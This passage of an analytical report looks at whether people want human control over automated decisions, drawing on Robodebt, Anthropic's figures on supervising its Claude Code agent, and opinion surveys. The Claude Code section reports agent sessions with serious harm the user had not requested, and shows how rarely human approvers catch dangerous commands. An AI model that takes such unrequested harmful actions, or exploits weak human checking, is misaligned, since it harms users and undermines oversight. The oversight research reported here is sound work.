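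The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains the calculation. The software took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it equally among 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income for the other half. His A$26,000 averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight, so he would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefits. Unless he could show otherwise, the department would demand some of his benefits back.

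The recipient had in effect become the reviewer. He knew when he had worked, but he might need to find payslips from five years earlier. He could also contest only his own debt, so the averaging method would keep producing the same error for everyone else with irregular work.

Robodebt applied fixed rules, so people could see its flaw without understanding machine learning. The royal commission called its automation "extremely rigid" in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Control failed because the people with authority over the whole scheme did not get the information they needed. The cabinet committee that approved it in March 2015 saw a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the Department of Social Services' earlier advice that averaging was unlawful.

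The department could pause the scheme, and did so in January 2017, after public criticism, to make improvements. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it. The anti-corruption commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

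The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The Federal Court also ruled against the scheme late that year. The government then cancelled debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected. The scheme affected more than 500,000 people, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

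The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by misleading officials who were preparing the 2015 proposal and Serena Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions from its investigation are not admissible in a criminal court.

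Responsibility for Robodebt lay with senior officials, and the scheme had no low-ranking person like Vasquez who was close enough to each harm to take the blame. Establishing that responsibility took inquiries that ended more than a decade after work on the scheme began. Even then, the two corruption findings were about misleading other officials, not the averaging itself.

### When review works

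Robodebt was also a benefits system in which review eventually worked. The Solicitor-General and the Federal Court examined the averaging method, so their conclusions affected every debt that depended on it, which an appeal against a single debt could not do by itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency identify appeals that raise significant legal issues and alert senior officials to them. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, publication of the rules behind automated decisions, and a body with power to audit them. These measures would help information about individual errors reach someone who can change the system.

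One modest advantage of the older practice of checking files by hand was that an officer could ask about a mismatch in the records and find an innocent explanation before the department claimed a debt. But involving staff was not enough to make the process sound. The first version of Robodebt was called the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process", according to Services Australia, which now runs the benefits system.

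Successful oversight leaves less of a record, because a mistake that a caseworker promptly notices and corrects doesn't lead to a royal commission. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg died. Across all its test sites, the company recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Those figures leave out any crash that an operator prevented. The figures also don't establish that operators were usually attentive, because the software may not have needed help on most trips.

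Case reports are good evidence of how oversight can fail but poor evidence of how often it does. Investigators also know in hindsight which moments mattered, whereas an operator has to stay alert for a whole shift without knowing which ones will.

### How people supervise AI agents

Usage records from AI agents include uneventful supervision as well as failures. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes and runs code for users. Until August 2026, users had to approve each action by default (human in the loop), but they could turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent while it worked (human on the loop).

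Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users let the agent run with full automatic approval more often, and also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

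Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking every step to watching for when they need to step in. The Decoder puts more emphasis on how small the increase in interruptions was. Both readings fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still did not interrupt the agent in about 91% of turns.

The most experienced group were also unusually heavy users. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked giving the agent freedom may have stopped using it long before reaching that number, which could account for some of the apparent effect of experience.

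People mostly interrupted the agent to get the work right. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, people had received enough help to carry on alone. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

On the most complex tasks, the agent also paused to ask questions more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This reduces the need for constant watching, but only when the agent recognizes its own uncertainty. Among other companies' agents built on Claude, people were also less involved in difficult work. They had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

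### Approving 97% of requests

By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that step-by-step approval was not working well. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions began with these requests switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Most of the permission requests were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The contrast with plans is more informative. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants done, while permission requests can arrive by the dozen and may concern an obscure command in the middle of other work. People seem more willing to control the direction of a task than each step, though rejecting a plan may simply be the easiest way to revise it. Spatola describes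 a similar pressure in offices, where scarce time and productivity targets make routine acceptance rational.

Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

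Adding human review to the checker would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six that the checker missed. However, the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and developers may take more care with their own files. The comparison also left out how many safe commands the testers and the checker would each have blocked, which matters for the same reasons as the loan officer's errors.

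Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent, and the August ones accompanied an announcement promoting the automated checker.

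### What the behaviour says about preferences

These records don't show that people care little about controlling AI, because a user who switches off permission requests leaves the same record whatever the reason. One user may place little value on control. Another may value it highly but trust the agent after months of good results. A third may find the interruptions unbearable and accept a risk they dislike, and a fourth may have copied a colleague's settings.

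Defaults also make it harder to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. While manual approval was the default, some of the people who approved each action had never changed the setting. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated checker the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. If researchers compared manual approval rates before and after that date, people would appear to be giving up control even if their preferences had not changed. Researchers could randomly assign the default to measure how much of the behaviour it explains. They could also make manual approval easier and see whether more people chose it.

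The stakes in these records are mostly low. Software engineering accounted for almost half of agents' actions through Anthropic's developer interface, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Programmers who let an agent edit files can usually restore the old version, and they chose both the agent and the task, unlike loan applicants or benefit recipients. Programmers' willingness to stop checking is therefore weak evidence about how much human control people want over decisions that others make about them.

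## Polls that ask about human control by itself

In 2026, several American pollsters asked people directly about human control over AI, including over decisions that banks, hospitals and welfare agencies make about them. Large majorities said they wanted human control, but the questions concerned at least three different things. Some were about whether governments and companies should make sure that people can always direct AI as a whole or shut it down. Others were about whether a person should make or check individual decisions, such as who gets a loan. A third group was about whether people should have a right to deal with a human being instead of a machine.

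A bank could meet any one of these demands without meeting the other two. One bank's regulator might be able to switch off the lending software at any time, although no officer reads the files and rejected applicants can only complain to a chatbot. A second bank might have an officer decide every loan but never let applicants speak to that officer. A third might let software make every decision but offer each rejected applicant a meeting with someone who can reverse the refusal. Someone who tells a pollster that human control is very important might approve of one of these banks and strongly object to the others.

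### Keeping AI as a whole under control

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

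This poll is good evidence about American adults in general. NORC selects its panel members at random instead of letting people sign up, and the margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points.

People were about as likely to give a high rating to protecting American workers as to human control. Most also gave high ratings to minimising environmental harm and growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. The list did not include safety, so the poll cannot show whether people put human control above or below it. "Human control" was also the closest match on the list for someone who mainly feared that AI would injure or kill people, and they may have rated it highly for that reason.

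People may also have had quite different dangers in mind, which a rating of "very important" doesn't distinguish. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the killer robots in *The Terminator*.

The AP-NORC poll also leaves open which humans should have control. It asked about the government's priorities, but Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it. Many people apparently want the government to keep AI under control but don't have much faith in the politicians who would do it.

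The AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about more specific measures on 10 and 11 June 2026. Voters could agree, disagree or say they were not sure. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording and results for three statements about control:

- 86% agreed and 6% disagreed that there should be "a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems".
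- 84% agreed and 7% disagreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure that the risk is addressed.
- 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them".

Each statement gave voters only a reason to agree. The statement about Congress also combined a factual claim with a demand, so a voter who thought the risk was small but worth guarding against had no accurate answer. The institute did not mention that waiting until companies can demonstrate control could delay useful products for years. In the published questionnaire, the statements come after questions that mention cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. If voters answered in that order, they had just been reminded of those dangers.

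The off switch is also vague. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges that the statement did not specify a mechanism and lists several possibilities, from controlling access to specialised chips to cutting a data centre's power. It adds that researchers still regard reliable shutdown as unsolved. Voters therefore agreed that a guaranteed switch should exist without having to consider whether anyone could build one, who would control it, or what else would stop working when somebody used it.

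### What the institute's forced choices compared

In other parts of the poll, the institute did make voters choose, but between ways of regulating AI. It described three policies and offered them in pairs. Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no requirements, and users alone would be responsible for anything illegal they did with them. A ban would outlaw systems more powerful than existing ones until research showed they would be safe. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to take safety and security measures, including some to stop their models from helping people make bioweapons and from "evading human control".

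| Policies offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

These choices don't show whether voters value control more than safety, because the guardrails include both. Voters who worry only about bioweapons would choose the same policy as voters who worry only about runaway AI.

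The results show how much apparent support for a ban depends on the alternative. The same voters read the same description of a ban twice, and 63% chose it over no regulation but only 21% chose it over guardrails. The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. If the poll had asked about a ban without naming an alternative, each voter would have had to imagine one.

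Voters also saw some proposals with arguments for and against, including one for the United States to develop shared safety standards with other countries. The institute told them that supporters say dangers such as loss of human control cross borders, while opponents say such agreements could slow America down while China carries on without restrictions. Voters favoured the proposal by 55% to 26%. International standards are a different policy from an off switch, so the gap between 55% and 86% does not measure the effect of hearing objections. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that 86% would support every policy needed to provide the switch.

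The institute recruited voters through online panels that people choose to join. Its reported margin of error of 4.2 points accounts for chance variation, but not for the possibility that people who join such panels think differently about AI from other voters. As an advocacy group, the institute also chooses its questions with a purpose. To its credit, it published their full wording, so readers can easily find their weaknesses.

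### A person in the decision

Researchers from Rutgers and Northeastern universities surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than 1 in 10 would let unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for medical treatment.

Between 45% and 54% of respondents, depending on the decision, said that AI should have no part in it at all, so the poll does not show that more than 90% want a human in the loop. Even a loan officer's careful review of every score would not satisfy people who want the bank to stop scoring applicants by computer. Only 34% would allow AI to assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26% would allow this for parole. Support for human oversight of AI in these decisions is therefore much lower than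 opposition to unsupervised AI.

The Rutgers sample was large, but a market research company recruited it online without random selection. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, internet use and several other traits. Weighting helps, but it cannot correct for differences they did not measure.

People seem more willing to accept AI when less depends on the result. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center from 22 to 28 June 2026, using a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling addresses. For each of several medical tasks, people could accept AI with human review, accept it without review, or reject it. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a regional news report, gives some of the results. For translating health information,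 52% accepted AI with human review, 26% accepted it without review and 12% rejected it. For insurance decisions, 46% rejected AI and only 5% accepted it without review.

About half or more of respondents would accept AI that analyses scans or laboratory results if a person reviews its work. But 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. Someone could consistently give both answers if they accept AI as an aid but don't want a doctor to depend on it.

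Pew's design has an advantage over a general question about human control because it asked the same people about several tasks with the same options. The differences between tasks therefore probably reflect people's views and not just the wording. A quarter of adults did not think a translation needed checking. Someone could hold that view and still tell AP-NORC that it is extremely important to keep AI under human control.

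### Wanting a human even if the AI is better

Some people might want a human involved in a decision only because they think AI makes more mistakes. To remove that reason, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 randomly selected US adults how they would want their medical scans read if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. In the telephone poll, conducted from 19 to 23 March 2026, 81% preferred a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

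Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, interprets this as a lack of trust in AI. That may be true of many respondents, but the 81% could also have assumed that two readers are safer than one. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person to a more accurate AI tends to make the results worse, but Quinnipiac did not tell respondents this. A patient who knew it might still want a doctor involved, to explain the diagnosis or answer for a mistake, though they would have to accept some loss of accuracy.

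The 14% who chose a human alone are more informative. If they accepted the premise that AI had been proven better, they knowingly preferred the less accurate reader. But those who distrust AI may have doubted the premise. So at most 14%, and possibly none, clearly put a human reader above accuracy, and the much larger group who chose both might be trying to get as much accuracy as possible.

Quinnipiac also found that 80% of respondents would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. Opposition to the military using AI to select targets was much lower, at 51%, with 36% in support, even though the modern debate about meaningful human control began with weapons. The question did not say whether a person would approve each target, so some supporters may have pictured software that suggests targets to an officer, and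 some opponents a machine that fires by itself.

None of these questions specifies how thorough the human supervision should be. Someone who asks for human review probably pictures a doctor who studies the scan or a loan officer who reads the bank statements, but an officer with 28.8 seconds per file would also count as a human reviewer. The polls therefore give organisations little support for adding a perfunctory check, even though such a check might satisfy the wording people agreed to.

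### Reaching a person and having a say

In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 US adults, more than 73% wanted the law to guarantee that they could deal with a human being at benefits offices, schools and courts and in medical care, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). People affected by a decision could use this guarantee themselves. Support for it crossed party lines and extended to people with the most positive views of AI. Someone may like the benefits office's chatbot but still want to reach a person when their case is unusual.

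This demand allows a lot of automation. If only 1 in 50 benefit claimants asked for a person, the agency could meet the demand in full while software handled the other 49. Requiring a person to approve every decision would take far more staff time, and might still leave claimants unable to speak to anyone.

A right to interact with a person can also be weaker than it sounds, because a clerk who reads out the software's decision and has no power to change it would satisfy it. An Australian who received a wrongful Robodebt notice needed someone who could cancel the debt, and ideally someone who could stop the income averaging that produced it. Europe's GDPR goes further than a right to conversation by letting people contest certain automated decisions. To learn whether people demand this, pollsters would have to ask about authority to reverse the decision as well as access to a person.

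Some people want to decide whether an organisation uses AI on them at all. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 53% of respondents said they had little or no say over whether a health care provider used AI in their care. In the same poll, 63% wanted more say and 21% were comfortable with the amount they had. The figures come from the same June survey as Pew's later report.

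Having this kind of say is part of human autonomy, which can conflict with human oversight. A patient who is free to choose might prefer to get an AI's answer immediately rather than wait a week for a doctor to review it. If the hospital requires the review, it keeps control over its AI but takes that choice away from the patient.

Patients can't have a say over AI in their care unless they know it is being used. Most adults (72%) called it extremely or very important for providers to tell patients when they use AI, but 46% were unsure whether any of their own providers had ever used it. Even when AI is used to schedule an appointment, 56% thought their provider should tell them. Disclosure is a modest demand, though, because a hospital can tell patients it uses AI without letting anyone refuse it.

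### What a high rating can show

A rating question asks how important one thing is, without setting it against others. People can therefore call everything important at no cost. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% gave human control a high rating and about 80% gave one to protecting workers. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, most people must have given high ratings to both:

*80% + 80% − 100% = 60%*

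At least about 6 in 10 adults would therefore have to choose if a policy helped one goal at the expense of the other. Their ratings don't show which goal they would choose, because the published percentages would be the same whether all of them put workers first or all of them put human control first.

Combining answers also hides differences in how important people consider each goal. Someone who rates protecting workers "extremely" important and human control "very" important ranks protecting workers higher, but both answers count equally towards the 8 in 10.

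The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that when a pollster asked American voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards the economy. They did not necessarily think that losing control would do less harm, since people can worry more about a smaller danger if they think it is much more likely. But the comparison showed a difference that AP-NORC's nearly equal ratings had not.

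Polls can also find majorities for two attitudes that seem opposed. Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 32 countries and found that, on average, 52% of those under 35 were nervous about AI and 56% were excited about it, so at least 8% must have been both. A news story that reported only one of these majorities would be accurate but incomplete.

Another weakness of agree-or-disagree statements is that some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. The AI Policy Institute could have tested for this by showing a random half of the voters it polled the opposite statement, such as that companies should be free to build very powerful AI without a guaranteed off switch. If 86% agreed with one statement and 30% with the other, at least some of the agreement would have come from the form of the question.

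People may also have a firm view about who should be in charge without knowing much about the systems involved. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. But when respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average, and daily users did hardly better. People don't need technical knowledge to want a human to decide on parole, but they may not know whether approving each decision or monitoring the whole system would prevent more mistakes, so polls are a poor guide to that choice.

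Despite these limits, the ratings are informative. In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 people gave a high rating to human control and only about half to innovation, so they did not call everything equally important. Very few voters rejected the AI Policy Institute's statements, even though "disagree" was as easy to choose as "agree", which is strong evidence that hardly anyone in America opposes human control over AI in principle. Democrats and Republicans answered similarly, so a politician who promises human control runs little risk of offending either side.

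Adding safety to AP-NORC's list would have been useful but might not have shown much about how people rank it against human control. If 85% had called safety highly important, at least 65% would have rated both highly. A pollster would have to make those people choose between the two to learn which they would give up.

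## Surveys that make people rank human control against safety

Safety usually ranks above human control in surveys that force people to choose between goals, but the item that represents human control varies widely. In some surveys it is human autonomy, in others it is a person's power over a machine's decision, and in one it is "keeping humans in charge".

### How a survey forces an order

Suppose a bank asks 100 customers about four goals for its lending software: safety, human control, privacy and low cost. Every customer calls every goal very important, so the ratings show no difference between them. But the customers do have an order in mind:

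- 60 would put safety first, then human control, privacy and low cost.
- 25 would put human control first, then safety, privacy and low cost.
- 15 would put privacy first, then safety, human control and low cost.

The bank could ask customers to rank all the goals. It could instead let each customer pick a limited number, here two, although researchers often ask for five from a longer list. It could also describe a conflict between two goals, in which more safety would mean less human control, and ask which should take priority.

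The last method is maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). People see several short lists and pick the most and the least important item in each. Four goals make four possible lists of three, and each goal appears in three of them. To score a goal, the bank subtracts the number of "least important" picks from the number of "most important" picks, then divides by the number of times customers saw the goal. Scores range from −1 to 1.

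| Method | Safety | Human control | Privacy | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated very important | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ranked first | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Picked in the top two | 100% | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Preferred when safety and control conflict | 75% | 25% | – | – |
| MaxDiff score | 0.73 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −1.00 |

Every row comes from the same customers' answers. A newspaper could truthfully report either that 85% of them put human control among their top two priorities or that they prefer safety to human control by three to one.

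How the list divides up goals also affects the result. Suppose the bank splits safety into two goals, avoiding wrongful refusals and avoiding ruinous loans, and customers rank both where they had ranked safety. The 60 customers who care most about safety now use both of their top two picks on it. The share of customers who rank human control in their top two falls from 85% to 25%, although nobody values it less. The paired conflict doesn't have this problem because it involves only two goals.

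Forced choices also remove the effect of differences in how people use rating scales. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about AI regulation in several countries, Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than other respondents did. The study attributes this mostly to habits in using rating scales, which cannot affect a choice between two proposals.

However, a forced choice gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. A customer who would give up almost any amount of control for a little more safety counts the same as one who is almost indifferent between the two.

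### Safety against autonomy in an American survey

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick their top five values, rate values, and choose between pairs of values in conflict. They surveyed three American groups: a sample matched to the census (516 people), crowdworkers who do small online tasks for pay (607), and people who work on AI (140). These counts exclude respondents who failed more than one attention check.

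Respondents first picked the five values they considered most important for AI systems from a list of 12. The list included safety, privacy, performance, fairness, transparency, accountability and autonomy, along with broader values such as dignity and solidarity. In the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability.

Autonomy was among the other eight values. Everyone had five picks, so the shares for the 12 values must add up to 500%. The four most popular values accounted for more than 256 percentage points, so the other eight averaged less than 31% each. Random picks would have given each value about 42%.

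The AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the census-matched sample did, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of their profession.

Respondents then considered four uses of AI: a bank predicting whether applicants will repay and automatically rejecting thousands of them, a clinic adjusting treatment plans based on predicted disease, a marketing company targeting advertisements, and a streaming service recommending films.

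For some of these uses, respondents had to say what developers should do when two values conflicted. In one version, they read that reducing harm might require "limiting people's choices and control". In the reverse version, they read that giving people choices and control might introduce additional risks. They could express a strong or weak preference, or say they were undecided.

All three groups favoured safety over autonomy. The preference was weaker for film recommendations than for loans, which makes sense because a bad film recommendation does little harm. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to choose safety. But what the AI was used for, respondents' group and their backgrounds together explained only about 4% of the variation in answers, so people within each group must have disagreed a good deal.

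Autonomy had already come last in the ratings. Jakesch and colleagues modelled how important people considered seven of the values. For the baseline respondent, a white man in the census-matched sample judging the bank's system, the estimated rating was 0.62 for autonomy and between 0.77 and 0.83 for the other six values, with safety at 0.80. Ratings can therefore reveal an order when one value is clearly less popular, but these hardly separated safety from privacy or fairness. Autonomy's rating was 0.10 higher for the clinic, so respondents apparently cared more about choice in medical treatment than in lending.

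The result depends on what respondents thought autonomy meant. Jakesch and colleagues explained that developers who respect autonomy make sure a system "provides choices to people and preserves or increases their control over their lives". This covers an applicant's freedom, but not a loan officer's power to override the software or a regulator's power to switch it off. A respondent who chose safety over autonomy at the bank accepted that the bank might limit applicants' choices to prevent harm, but could also have wanted an officer to review every refusal.

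Jakesch and colleagues counted part of what other surveys call human control as accountability. They defined an accountable system as one with clear responsibility and ways to appeal, and more than 60% of the census-matched sample put accountability in their top five. They also defined safety broadly, covering reliability as well as physical, emotional and psychological harm, so people with very different worries could all choose it.

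Jakesch and colleagues published their results in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. Their respondents judged systems that sort and predict, and few could have used an AI system that holds a conversation or carries out a task by itself.

### Control over what the machine does

Other surveys have used wording closer to human control. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) asked software developers to pick five of eight principles for AI tools they use at work. Reliability and safety came first, picked by 85% of developers, while 67% picked steerability, or how well people can direct the tool. That is only slightly more than the 62.5% each principle would have received if developers had picked at random.

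That comparison makes steerability look less popular than it was. Only 32% of developers picked fairness, and 32% picked inclusiveness. Someone who left out both still had to drop one of the other six principles, and at least two thirds of developers picked each of those six. These developers also direct their tools themselves, so the survey is weak evidence of what people want from a system that a bank uses on them.

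Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues (2024) tested 11 principles in *User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems*. One was very close to a human-in-the-loop arrangement: a person "should have the control over executing the decision" of an AI system. Another was that the system should respect human safety and neither harm people nor ignore them when they are in danger.

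In Germany, 225 people completed the survey in 2021. The researchers recruited them through social media and university networks, mainly in Berlin, and 57% were students, so the results may not apply to Germans in general. Each person considered one use of AI and saw 11 lists of five principles. Every principle appeared in five lists, and every pair appeared together in two.

Across all respondents, each principle therefore appeared 1,125 times. People picked human safety as most important 373 times and as least important 56 times. For human control, the figures were 224 and 255:

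*Human safety: (373 − 56) ÷ 1,125 = 0.28*

*Human control: (224 − 255) ÷ 1,125 = −0.03*

Human safety ranked first and human control eighth. But human control was the fourth most common choice for most important principle and also the fourth most common for least important, so its low rank is better evidence of disagreement than of indifference.

Human control's place also changed with the use of AI:

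| Use | Human control | Human safety |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to hire | 5th | 2nd |
| Predicting crime for the police | 4th | 1st |
| Self-driving cars | 10th | 1st |
| Delivery robots in hospitals | 5th | 1st |

Without the car group, human control would have looked like a fairly high priority. That group was the largest, with 69 people, so it influenced the overall ranking most. Fernholz and colleagues were considering fully driverless cars, which could not wait for a passenger to approve each turn of the wheel. It is therefore reasonable to want control over a hiring decision but not over a car's next move.

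Safety had an advantage similar to the one in the bank example, because protection against attacks and unauthorised use was a separate principle and ranked second. Respondents ranked audits to find and reduce errors fourth, and the ability to trace errors fifth. Both are ways for people to oversee a whole system, which the Germans in this survey may have cared about more than having a person in charge of each decision.

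Small differences in this ranking mean little. The principles in sixth and seventh place scored almost the same as human control. Also, 225 people with 11 lists each should have made 2,475 "most important" picks and as many "least important" ones, but the published counts add up to only 2,207 and 2,382. These shortfalls are far too small to explain human safety's lead.

### Conflicts inside a story

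Survey questions about abstract conflicts between values leave people to imagine what they would lose. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) instead gave 1,649 American adults ten stories about AI, most of them about an assistant responding to a user. Each story put two values in conflict, drawn from safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity.

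Participants saw every story twice, with the order of the options reversed, and Mitic and colleagues counted a choice only if it was the same both times. A participant's weight for a value was the share of these consistent choices in which they chose that value. If someone answered eight stories consistently and chose safety in three of them, safety had a weight of 3/8.

| Value | Participants who gave it the most weight |
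|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% |
| Honesty | 22.6% |
| Autonomy | 19.2% |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% |
| Equity | 7.6% |

Safety was the most common first choice, but its average weight was at most slightly higher than autonomy's, with both at about 0.20. People who put safety first usually did so by a small margin. Their average lead over their second value was 0.079, compared with 0.154 for people who put autonomy first. A count of first choices therefore exaggerates how much more these Americans valued safety.

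In about a fifth of cases, participants changed their answer when the order of the options changed. They took nine seconds longer on those stories, so they were probably torn between the options rather than careless. Asking each question only once would have recorded a definite preference in each of these cases.

In the story that set safety against autonomy, a man or woman is building a drone, supposedly to carry medical supplies to disaster areas. A drone that can carry heavy loads a long way could also do harm. In the safety option, the AI helps but steers the user towards a more modest design. In the autonomy option, it helps with the design the user asked for.

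Here the safety option gives the AI more influence over a person's project. Someone who thinks people should direct what AI does has a reason to choose autonomy, even though the user's freedom could endanger others. The loan officer's veto, by contrast, lets a person restrain a machine for the sake of a third party.

The survey also uses only one story for each conflict. In a story about lending, software rejects applicants from marginalised neighbourhoods three times as often as those from wealthy ones. Keeping the existing cutoffs counts as the safety option because it protects borrowers from debts they may be unable to repay. Someone could choose that option to protect the bank's money instead, and the survey would still count the answer as giving more weight to safety.

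Mitic and colleagues also gave the stories to AI models. Of the 23 models that answered consistently enough, none put autonomy first, and 80% of the human participants gave autonomy more weight than the average model did.

People can rank autonomy first when technology threatens it directly. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, showed 132 Australian university students videos of learning software, including software that tracked students' gaze or read their facial expressions. The students then compared six concerns in all 15 possible pairs and chose the more worrying one in each.

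From these choices, Han and colleagues estimated the strength of each concern with the Bradley–Terry model. If two concerns have strengths *a* and *b*, the model puts the chance that a student chooses the first at:

*a ÷ (a + b)*

Autonomy and privacy ranked highest, followed by transparency, accuracy, fairness and help with learning. The autonomy statement was about "not having choices about whether and how this technology is used". None of the six concerned physical safety. The closest was inaccuracy, which here meant that the software might misjudge when a student needed help. Students understandably found that less worrying than a compulsory camera.

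These students wanted control for themselves, and more human involvement did not always provide it. They preferred an on-screen hint to a visit from a teacher, partly because they wanted to manage their own learning and partly because they feared embarrassment in front of classmates.

### Surveys that put people near the top

Human control ranked much higher in Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* than in the German survey, although both used MaxDiff. Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what Americans expect of companies, surveyed 2,012 US adults online from 12 to 16 March 2026. "Keeping humans in charge" was among their top three priorities for AI. The other two were preventing harm, deception and manipulation, and protecting personal data and privacy.

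Respondents ranked all three higher than using AI to advance health, education and engineering. Concerns about jobs and the environment ranked lower still. The sample was not random, but Just Capital weighted it to match the census.

The result may differ from the German one because the surveys compared human control with different things. Fernholz and colleagues compared it with ten other ethical principles, including fairness, security and auditing. Just Capital's list also contained economic and environmental issues, which are easier to rank below human control. "Keeping humans in charge" is also a broader idea than controlling whether each decision takes effect. It could appeal both to someone who wants a doctor to make the diagnosis and to someone who fears that AI will take over the world.

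Just Capital describes all three top priorities as "safety concerns". On that view, human control is part of safety, and respondents were choosing between several kinds of protection. This fits Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight to reduce risks. But it makes the survey a poor test of whether people would sacrifice control or safety, since many respondents may have wanted humans in charge to prevent harm.

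An Australian survey, *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* (2022), asked people to choose between human and machine strengths. Researchers collected the answers in March 2020, a few months after the Federal Court ruled against Robodebt. The survey combined a random sample of about 2,450 people, who answered only some of the questions, with an online panel of 2,000, who answered all of them. Researchers weighted the panel to match the random sample more closely.

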